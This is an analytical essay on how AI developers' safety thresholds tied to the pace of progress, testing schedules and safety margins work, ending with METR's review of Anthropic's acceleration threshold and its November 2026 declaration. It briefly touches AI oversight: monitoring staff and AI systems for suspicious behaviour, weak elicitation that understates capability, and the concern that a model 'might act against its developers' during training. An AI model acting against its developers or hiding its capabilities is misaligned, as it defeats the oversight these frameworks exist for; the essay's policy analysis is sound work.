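### Rules based on the pace of progress

Like Anthropic's 2026 threshold, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds depends on the pace of progress. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" if its use in AI development has resulted in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company recommends stronger security at that point because a thief could use the model to develop still more powerful ones.

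The next level up depends on a model's ability instead, so a revised trend would not affect it. A model reaches that level when it can fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

To apply the acceleration level, Google DeepMind has to estimate the historical and current pace, then decide whether AI caused the difference. The definition gives no figure for "substantially" and no dates for "historical". The table shows how much those choices could matter by dividing METR's doubling time since 2019 (196 days on both of its suites) by its doubling times for more recent periods.

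| Recent period | Speed-up on the first suite | Speed-up on suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| Since 2024 | 1.8× | 2.2× |

If "substantially" meant twice as fast, only one of the four combinations would trigger the rule, although METR added no models between the two suites. All four figures understate the change from earlier rates, because the trend since 2019 includes the recent models. Google DeepMind's October finding of no significant end-to-end acceleration is directly relevant to this threshold, but another company with the same data could have chosen a different cutoff.

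OpenAI's April 2025 framework is more specific. One way for a model to reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Naming a year keeps the baseline from shifting as new models are added to the trend. A fivefold speed-up is also far larger than any of the differences in the table, so a change of task suite is unlikely to trigger the rule by mistake. But progress could run at three or four times its 2024 pace without meeting this test.

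In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act of late 2026 would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Such a limit is harder to apply than an alarm triggered by fast progress, because a company has to know in advance whether its next model will exceed the limit. If the limit were one doubling every five months (about 152 days), progress since 2023 would be within it on METR's first suite, where horizons doubled every 165 days, but would exceed it on suite 1.1, where they doubled every 131 days.

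Such a limit would also give companies a reason to underestimate growth. AISI's recent cyber trend is steeper when models are tested with a large token budget, so a company near the limit would benefit from testing with a small one. Koessler and colleagues similarly object that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low estimates of risk.

A limit on ability avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A revised doubling time would change when AI reached such a limit, but not the limit itself. Evaluators would still have to measure abilities beyond those of the people who design the tests.

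### Rules that depend on rivals

Some commitments loosen if other companies catch up. Google DeepMind may judge that releasing a model adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already public. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests that early voluntary promises could include an escape clause that lets a company drop them if a rival that ignores such rules is close to building more capable models.

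These provisions depend on the gap between companies. If a new doubling time applied equally to everyone, a six-month lag between the leading models and the best open ones would still be six months. If only the open models sped up, the lag would shrink, and a company could argue sooner that its own safeguards no longer made much difference.

### Test schedules and forecasts

A company with a level trigger still has to test often enough to notice when a model reaches it. Anthropic's 2023 policy tied testing to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, Anthropic would test each time effective compute grew fourfold. It would also design the tests to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the level of concern. Serious tests take a long time, so this buffer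 was meant to let training continue safely during them.

The two numbers fit together. Let E be the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of concern. The tests give a warning from E/6 upwards. In the worst case, evaluators test a model just below E/6 and see no warning. Their next test comes at four times that amount:

4 × E/6 = ⅔E

The company therefore gets its warning by the time effective compute reaches two-thirds of E. Effective compute can then still grow 1.5-fold before the model reaches the level of concern.

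Under this schedule, tests become more frequent when compute grows faster, without anyone revising the policy. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, Anthropic's rule requires a test about every seven months. If it grows 30-fold, the interval falls to about five months. The rule's weakness is its assumption about how compute relates to ability. If models reached the level of concern at three times the compute where the warning begins, instead of six, the next test could come at 4/3 of E, after the model had reached that level.

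In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test its models as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The breakthrough condition covers some cases that a rule based only on compute would miss, but it relies on someone recognising the breakthrough in time.

Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test models often enough to have warning before one reached a critical level. The current framework adds alert thresholds, which flag that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment, so setting them requires a forecast. Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert thresholds if models are improving so quickly that its safety margin looks too small.

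A hypothetical example shows how revising the doubling time would change an alert threshold, although Google DeepMind does not define its critical levels as time horizons. Suppose the critical level is a horizon of 32 hours and the next full assessment is six months away. With a doubling time of 8 months, horizons grow 1.7-fold in those six months, so the alert should be set at 19 hours. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, they grow 2.4-fold, so it should be set at 13 hours. A model with a 15-hour horizon would not trigger the older alert, but on the faster trend its successors would have a 36-hour horizon by the next assessment.

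When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind may update the threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether such an update is justified or just convenient for the company. Koessler and colleagues favour setting limits in advance because companies have strong incentives to argue afterwards that a risk is acceptable. A fixed alert threshold would avoid that problem but could become useless as soon as the trend changed.

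The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) has a chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, each company that signs the code must define tiers of systemic risk and estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) offers developers a sample framework that draws mainly on this chapter and includes a section on risk tiers.

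When the estimated doubling time changes, a forecast of when a model will reach the next safety tier becomes outdated, though a range that reflects the uncertainty may still hold. Suppose the next tier is three doublings above a company's best model. Based on METR's 95% intervals for the doubling time since 2023, that tier is about 13 to 21 months away on the first suite and about 11 to 16 months away on suite 1.1. These ranges overlap, but a company that had published only the central date would have to change it from 16 months away to 13.

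Companies also use forecasts to plan safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes a company that expects dangerous abilities in a given number of years and gives its security teams the resources to be ready by then. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next safety level. If the estimated doubling time shortens, new staff and secure facilities may not be ready in time, even though the threshold hasn't changed.

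The same is true of public institutions. In September 2024, Karnofsky imagined one to two more years of voluntary commitments, followed by growing use of formal standards and outside audits. He thought practices might be mature enough for regulation after about two years, and warned that if progress was fast, if-then commitments might not be ready to contain the risks. Over two years, horizons grow eightfold if they double every 8 months and about 34-fold if they double every 4.7 months. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical in September 2026, two years after Karnofsky's paper came out, while it was still rewriting its voluntary framework.

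## How much margin does a threshold need when the doubling time is uncertain?

Safeguards take time to build, so a company needs a warning while its models are still some distance below the dangerous level. That distance is the safety margin. If safeguards take L months to prepare and time horizons double every D months, horizons double L/D times during the preparation. The warning therefore has to come at

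warning level = dangerous level × 2^(−L/D)

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, sets a dangerous level for cyber risk, which a model reaches when it succeeds half the time on attack problems that take a median expert eight hours. The table applies the formula to that level, with nine months of preparation. The doubling time in the last row is close to the 2.8 months that another revision as large as AISI's would produce.

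| Doubling time | Margin in doublings | Warning level | Warning for an 8-hour danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.1 | 46% | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 1.9 | 27% | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| 3 months | 3 | 12.5% | 1 hour |

A company that planned on a doubling time of 8 months would start building safeguards when its best model had a horizon of 3 hours 40 minutes. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months instead, its models would reach 8 hours 5.3 months later, and the safeguards would be almost four months late.

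The margin depends only on the ratio of L to D, so a company can also reduce it by preparing faster. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes an imaginary developer that keeps testing its safeguards after release and corrects any dangerous deployment within one month, by restricting access if necessary. With L at one month, the warning level is 92%, 86% or 79% of the dangerous level for the three doubling times, so the choice among them hardly matters. But restricting access only helps if nobody has stolen the model, and a company can't build strong protection against theft in a month.

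### The time between tests

A model can pass the warning level unnoticed between two tests. In six months, horizons grow 1.7-fold with a doubling time of 8 months, 2.4-fold with 4.7 months and 4-fold with 3 months. In the worst case, a model scores just below the warning level and the next test comes I months later. The warning level then has to be

dangerous level × 2^(−(L + I)/D)

With nine months of preparation and six months between tests, the warning level is 27%, 11% or 3% of the dangerous level, depending on the doubling time. In the eight-hour example, the lowest of these is a horizon of only 15 minutes. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, testing every month instead of every six months roughly doubles the warning level, from 11% to 23%.

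The early company frameworks left much less room than this. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, and to design warning tests that a model would pass while still sixfold short of a critical level. Because the interval and the margin were equal, a model that just missed the warning at one test could be at the critical level by the next. (Google DeepMind also aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress, again with an equal margin.) Anthropic's 2023 policy, with tests at every fourfold increase and a sixfold margin, left at least a 1.5-fold increase between the warning and the critical level. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that increase takes about two months.

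Two months is enough time to run an evaluation, which takes METR at least one to two weeks, but not to build safeguards that take nine months. These margins make sense only if the safeguards are nearly ready or the company is willing to pause. Google DeepMind promised that if a model passed the warning tests too early, it would pause further deployment or development, or add other protocols such as more precise tests. A pause can provide the missing lead time, so a company that would pause needs a smaller margin.

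The formula also assumes that a test always detects a model above the warning level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, drop that assumption. They give tests a sensitivity r(y) at each level of danger y, and calculate the chance of missing a model that has crossed the threshold as

exp(−∫ r(y) dy)

with the integral running from the threshold to the model's true level. A model far above the threshold is therefore easier to catch than one just past it, provided that the tests cover the levels in between.

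In their illustration, danger ranges from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and models become one unit more dangerous per time step. Sensitive tests detect the crossing after half a step on average. Tests with a quarter of the sensitivity take 1.5 steps and miss the crossing almost 10% of the time. If the weaker tests lose most of their remaining sensitivity above level 6, the chance of a miss rises to 40%. The numbers are invented, but if one step were one doubling, a lag of 1.5 steps would last about seven months at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

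Bova and colleagues also moved the threshold up into the range where tests are weak, and the chance of a miss rose above 80%, even for tests that had been sensitive at lower levels. METR's January suite is similarly weak above 16 hours. A second advantage of a wide margin is therefore that it puts the warning at a level where evaluators have more tasks and can measure better.

### An uncertain starting point

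To forecast when its models will reach a threshold, a company needs to know how capable they are now and how fast they are improving. Going from a one-hour horizon to a 40-hour working week takes 5.3 doublings. With doubling times of 8, 4.7 and 3 months, that takes 43, 25 and 16 months respectively. A company that needs nine months to prepare would have to start by month 34, 16 or 7.

Those dates are only as accurate as the one-hour figure they start from. METR's interval for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a range of 2.7 doublings, or nearly 13 months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. By comparison, revising the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 changes the nine-month margin by only 0.8 doublings.

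The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the length of the forecast, while an error in the starting point stays the same size. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. Forecasts based on the two ends of that interval diverge by about 0.1 doublings a month, so they would take 28 months to differ by 2.7 doublings, the uncertainty in the starting point. With METR's more usual uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction, they would take 21 months to differ by as much as the starting point does. The real time is probably shorter, because METR's interval leaves out the scatter of models around the trend. Still, a company that needs a few months to prepare would usually gain more from measuring its current model well than from refining the trend.

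Weak elicitation can put the starting point far too low. On AISI's cyber tasks, a larger token budget alone lengthened the best models' horizons by 2.8 doublings. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, in the original version of one benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

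Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. METR found much smaller differences when it compared scaffolds, so the GPT-4 Turbo result is probably not typical. But a company that treats its measurement error as a factor of two in either direction would consider such a jump practically impossible.

### Choosing a planning value

A company that plans for its middle estimate will be late about half the time. Planning this way is reasonable only if being late is no worse than being early.

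The newsvendor rule deals with unequal costs. It takes its name from a newspaper seller who has to order copies before knowing how many people will want one. Let M be the margin that turns out to be necessary and m the margin the company chooses, both in doublings. Each doubling of shortfall costs c_late, and each doubling of excess costs c_early. Widening m slightly saves money if M is larger than m and wastes money if M is smaller. The best choice is the point where the two effects balance:

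c_late · P(M > m) = c_early · P(M < m)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so

P(M ≤ m) = c_late/(c_late + c_early)

If acting too late is nine times as harmful as acting too early, the company should plan for the 90th percentile of the margin it might need. When only the doubling time is uncertain, that means using the 10th percentile of the doubling time, because shorter doubling times require wider margins.

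The next table applies the rule to the eight-hour example with a cost ratio of nine to one. The central estimate of the doubling time is 4.7 months, with the same 95% interval as in the earlier eight-model example with a scatter of half a doubling (3.7 to 6.5 months). The central estimate of the preparation time is nine months, with a standard deviation of three months. The current horizon could be off by a factor of two in either direction. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with horizons on a logarithmic scale.

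| What is uncertain | Margin in doublings | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9 | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| Doubling time | 2.3 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Doubling time and current horizon | 2.7 | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| Doubling time, current horizon and preparation time | 3.0 | 59 minutes |

Of the three uncertainties, the one about the doubling time adds the least to the margin. Uncertainty about the preparation time, taken alone, adds more than twice as much. A company that has never built a particular safeguard may therefore learn more from a trial run than from a better estimate of the doubling time.

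With all three uncertainties, the warning level is 85 minutes if late safeguards are three times as bad as early ones, and 32 minutes if they are 99 times as bad. A company might set this ratio too low because it pays the full cost of early safeguards, while other people suffer much of the harm from late ones. If the true ratio is nine to one but the company bears only a third of the harm from late safeguards, it will calculate a warning level of 85 minutes instead of 59.

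Published guidance allows this kind of calculation but doesn't require it. METR's template has spaces for the dates by which a developer expects to exceed its current risk tier with 10%, 50% and 90% probability. A company with a cost ratio of nine to one should have its safeguards ready by the 10% date. The EU's Code of Practice, whose text appears in *AI Act Documents*, requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after testing, weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The margin must also allow for safeguards that fail or that users get around, which the formula here leaves out. The Code sets no numerical margin, but companies must report the details of theirs to the EU's AI Office.

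The newsvendor rule relies on assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that each extra doubling of lateness does the same amount of harm. If the harm grows faster than that, the company should plan beyond the 90th percentile. The rule also assumes that the company can measure the harm from a late warning and from an early one in the same units, that it knows the probabilities, and that it decides only once. In practice, a company can revise its margin after each new model, which makes an early warning easier to correct.

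Barnett and Thiergart question whether there will be any warning at all. A margin works only if weaker forms of a dangerous ability appear first and evaluators notice them in time. A breakthrough in training or elicitation could produce the weaker and dangerous forms at once, and then no margin would be wide enough. If the risk is misuse, a company could still test the finished model and decide not to release it. But training and internal use are already risky for a model that might act against its developers, so a test at the end could come too late.

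### Which way past errors went

A company should also correct its central estimate if past estimates were wrong in a consistent direction. Headline doubling times from both AISI and METR have mostly shortened, though different start dates and tasks explain part of this.

Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared predictions with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

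Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. A company that trusted this forecast and allowed nine months to prepare would have started around the beginning of April, less than a month before the horizon reached three hours. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

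Not every forecast was too slow. Todd thinks his own forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was about right on a mathematics benchmark and an AI research benchmark, and fairly close on two others. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where it was 20 percentage points too low. That was one benchmark in one year, but like AISI's revision, it suggests that progress was faster than expected in cybersecurity, where companies already have thresholds.

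The misses may also share a cause. Todd attributes many of his own to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. If others did the same, their misses are mostly one shared mistake. Todd had corrected for it by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. A 4.7-month estimate already uses the faster trend, so shortening it now because past forecasts were too slow might correct for the same error twice.

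Several corrections have instead lowered individual models' horizons. For example, using only private tasks and correcting for errors in the human times lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes. That drop is 1.2 doublings, or more than five months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. A company that used the 12-hour figure could have started its preparations that much too early.

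### What an early warning costs

A company that plans for the 90th percentile will be early nine times out of ten. In the example with all three uncertainties, its safeguards would typically be ready about five months before they were needed. Meanwhile it would pay for extra security and monitoring, and its filters might block some legitimate users.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it explained that some models had clearly come close to its thresholds but it could not tell whether they had passed them, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such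 studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Anthropic put these safeguards in place in May 2025 and considers their cost to the company reasonable. The greater drawback may have been political. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty made its case weak. A wider margin would produce more such warnings about models that are probably not yet dangerous.

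Repeated early warnings could also lead people to ignore a correct one. Bova and colleagues describe how staff under a tight deadline might dismiss a first warning as a false positive and then focus on justifying the dismissal. It is unclear how much this matters, because their mathematical model assumes that tests never give false positives.

Costs will probably rise as models become more capable. Anthropic warns that one company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in its earlier policy in place alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Starting on such safeguards too early would cost far more than the 2025 measures did, but starting too late would probably do more harm too, so a company would have to estimate the cost ratio again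 for each threshold.

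## What happened when Anthropic tied a threshold to the pace of progress?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, which is reached when its models improve at twice their earlier pace. Five days before, METR had published the most thorough outside estimate of that pace. METR estimated that it was 1.9 times the earlier one, but could plausibly be as low as 1.5 or as high as 2.8. Deciding whether Anthropic had met the threshold therefore took human judgment as well as measurement.

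### What counts as double the pace

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and has redefined it several times since. The current wording is in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic can meet the threshold either by having models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or by observing or expecting "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".

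The doubling has to hold against two baselines. One is the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to its research. The other is the fastest pace it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. The test is therefore

current pace ≥ 2 × (the higher of the two baselines)

It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, it must seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

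Double the pace means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the gain would be 81-fold in a year. For time horizons, the doubling time would halve, for example from eight months to four.

The July revision settled an internal question about whether the threshold would be met if AI greatly sped up research but good ideas became harder to find at the same rate, so that the overall pace of progress stayed the same. Anthropic decided that it would not, because the trend might continue. The company wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

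### What Anthropic has to do at the threshold

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to halt training at certain thresholds unless it could be sure of safety. It dropped that promise in February 2026, Semafor reported, partly because executives saw little sense in pausing alone while competitors continued.

Anthropic's current plan is to do more safety work. It would fund ambitious research into protecting its models from the world's best-equipped attackers. It would log all critical AI development in one place and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and an internal team that is better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. It would cover the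 results in its regular risk reports, which would have at least one outside reviewer. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the industry, including protection against malicious insiders up to the chief executive, but it will not commit to adopting them unilaterally.

Three firmer rules use the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses this threshold. If Anthropic heavily redacts a risk report that covers such a model, an outside party must review the full version. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A company with close rivals will rarely have that evidence. Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is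 contained. That delay lasts until Anthropic's own measures reduce risk at least as well as theirs.

All three rules apply to individual models, but pace is measured across a series of models. A company can therefore meet the threshold even when none of its current models does. The policy doesn't make clear whether the rules would then apply.

### Turning scores into a ratio

Anthropic measures its pace with AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The analyst plots the scores of successive leading models by date and fits a line with one break:

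score = a + s₁t + (s₂ − s₁) · max(0, t − b)

Here t is the date, b is the date of the break, a sets the starting level, and s₁ and s₂ are the slopes before and after the break. The speed-up is the ratio s₂/s₁. If scores rose by 8 index points a year before the break and 15.2 points a year after it, the ratio is 1.9. A ratio of 2 would require 16 points a year after the break, which is 0.8 points more.

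The ratio of two slopes is less certain than either slope. If each slope has a standard error of 10% and the errors are independent, the ratio has a standard error of about 14%, so an estimate of 1.9 would have a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.5. The errors are not quite independent, because the two lines have to meet at the break. A model scored too high near that date makes the first slope too steep and the second too shallow.

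The baseline matters just as much. Suppose the average pace before the break was 8 points a year, but the company once sustained 10 points a year over three generations of models. The policy requires the company to use the faster rate as the baseline, which lowers the ratio from 1.9 to 1.5.

The ratio is accurate only if an index point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, however large that amount is. If a point near the top represented only 70% as much progress as a point lower down, a ratio of 1.9 would really be 1.3. Like other capability scales, AECI has no natural unit that would rule this out.

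### The August report and the figure of 1.97

METR had already reviewed how Anthropic assessed the same risk in its first risk report, in February 2026. METR published two versions of that review (METR, 2026), and the second allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

The next report, published on 14 August, dealt directly with acceleration and covered models that Anthropic had on 15 July, one week after the new definition took effect. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into the company's products and systems. Anthropic publicly concluded that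 AI had made its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of 2.

METR also read the private version, which was less clear-cut and gave a central estimate just below 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one leading indicator, and considered "roughly two" more informative for the public than "less than two".

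METR had a point. In Anthropic's example, where the baseline pace brings a ninefold gain a year, double the pace brings an 81-fold gain and 1.97 times the pace brings a 76-fold gain, a difference no evaluator could detect. "Less than two" accurately described the central estimate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though this was not its best guess. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. The two organisations disagreed mainly about how to describe a close call.

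### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The review was part of a larger investigation. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They had benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and they held about 15 interviews. They didn't test the unreleased models themselves and had not asked to.

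METR took no payment other than free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked that member's work. Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

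METR mainly compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The table shows how much the speed-up depends on the analysis.

| METR's analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

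The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which stretches or compresses parts of the scale. According to Brinsa, most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so there is no strong reason to prefer the main estimate.

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent speed-up never happened. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so the lower ratio could understate its real progress.

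Newer, unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an Anthropic system card. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an analyst using only public models could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models stayed on the steeper line, which makes a lasting change more likely. METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees.

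### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

The interviews suggest how AI could help. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this estimate little weight. A faster programmer still has to wait for training runs, and many quick experiments lead nowhere.

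AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This matters for the policy's last condition, which is that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. The details behind METR's finding are among the parts that Anthropic removed.

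### The missing evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence.

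Anthropic said the information was redacted because it could help other AI developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Brinsa. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but gave the same reason for them and added that the details were commercially sensitive.

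That is a serious safety argument as well as a commercial one, since a safety-minded company might want to keep a method for accelerating AI research from its rivals. It doesn't explain why every intermediate figure had to be redacted, and outsiders can't judge whether that was necessary without seeing the figures. METR noted that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also found much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

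There is some reason to trust that judgement. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking to confirm what it already believed. But not everyone on the team agreed with the conclusion.

### The declaration of 10 November

Anthropic announced its decision in the prospectus for its planned public sale of shares. Zinner compared three versions of it. In the first, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November the company added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold.

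Anthropic based the decision on the progress it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that Anthropic did not think that model met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the card covered only that model, but someone who read only the card would have got the opposite impression.

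Acting on expectations makes sense here because a benchmark trend shows acceleration only after the faster research has produced several new models. By then, the research that the safeguards were meant to cover is over. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". If the rule counted only observed progress, Anthropic would almost always be late to declare that the threshold had been reached.

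The policy doesn't say how soon the expected doubling must come, though, so believing that AI will one day double the pace of AI research could arguably count. Anthropic's policy had the same wording in August, when its private estimate was just below 2 and it thought a higher figure plausible. A company that expected the trend to continue could have declared the threshold met then. Anthropic has not explained in its published documents what changed its expectations by November.

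### Cotra's argument that Anthropic had already crossed it

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compared METR's public findings with the policy's wording and concluded that "the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed." She reached this view four days before Anthropic announced its own. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had no part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted report.

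Her argument has two steps. First, METR found progress at about twice the earlier rate. Second, it attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI. The policy requires only that AI plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, so the second step is hard to dispute if METR's overall judgement is right.

Cotra then worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Overall progress combines training compute with better algorithms, and in the policy's example each brings a threefold gain in a normal year. If training compute keeps growing threefold, an 81-fold gain in one year requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress. Cotra herself estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as normal, and she widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

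Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling the rate takes four times the effective labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She then makes an allowance for the easiest improvements being used up sooner when research speeds up, and arrives at roughly tenfold.

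Cotra's estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but this agreement gives it only weak support. The staff figure comes from emoji votes, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Cotra's result is also sensitive to the starting figure. If both inputs contribute equally and AI explains the whole speed-up, a ratio of 1.9 means algorithms are improving 2.8 times as fast, which takes about eight times the labour. A ratio of 1.4 means they are improving 1.8 times as fast, which takes only about three times the labour. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain and allows for much higher or lower values.

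Her larger concern is that the speed-up could compound, with each generation of models making the next arrive sooner. If so, recognising the threshold a few months late would matter a great deal. But whether the speed-up compounds depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and most of the relevant evidence is redacted.

### The case that it had not been crossed

The simplest reply to Cotra is METR's own estimate. The main AECI figure is 1.9, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR's overall judgement of about 2 also relies on evidence Cotra could not examine.

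The choice of baseline is a second problem. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, but METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, and noted that this may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. If Anthropic had sustained a pace only 10% above that average over three generations, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.7. Cotra's summary uses a different baseline, the twelve months before October 2025.

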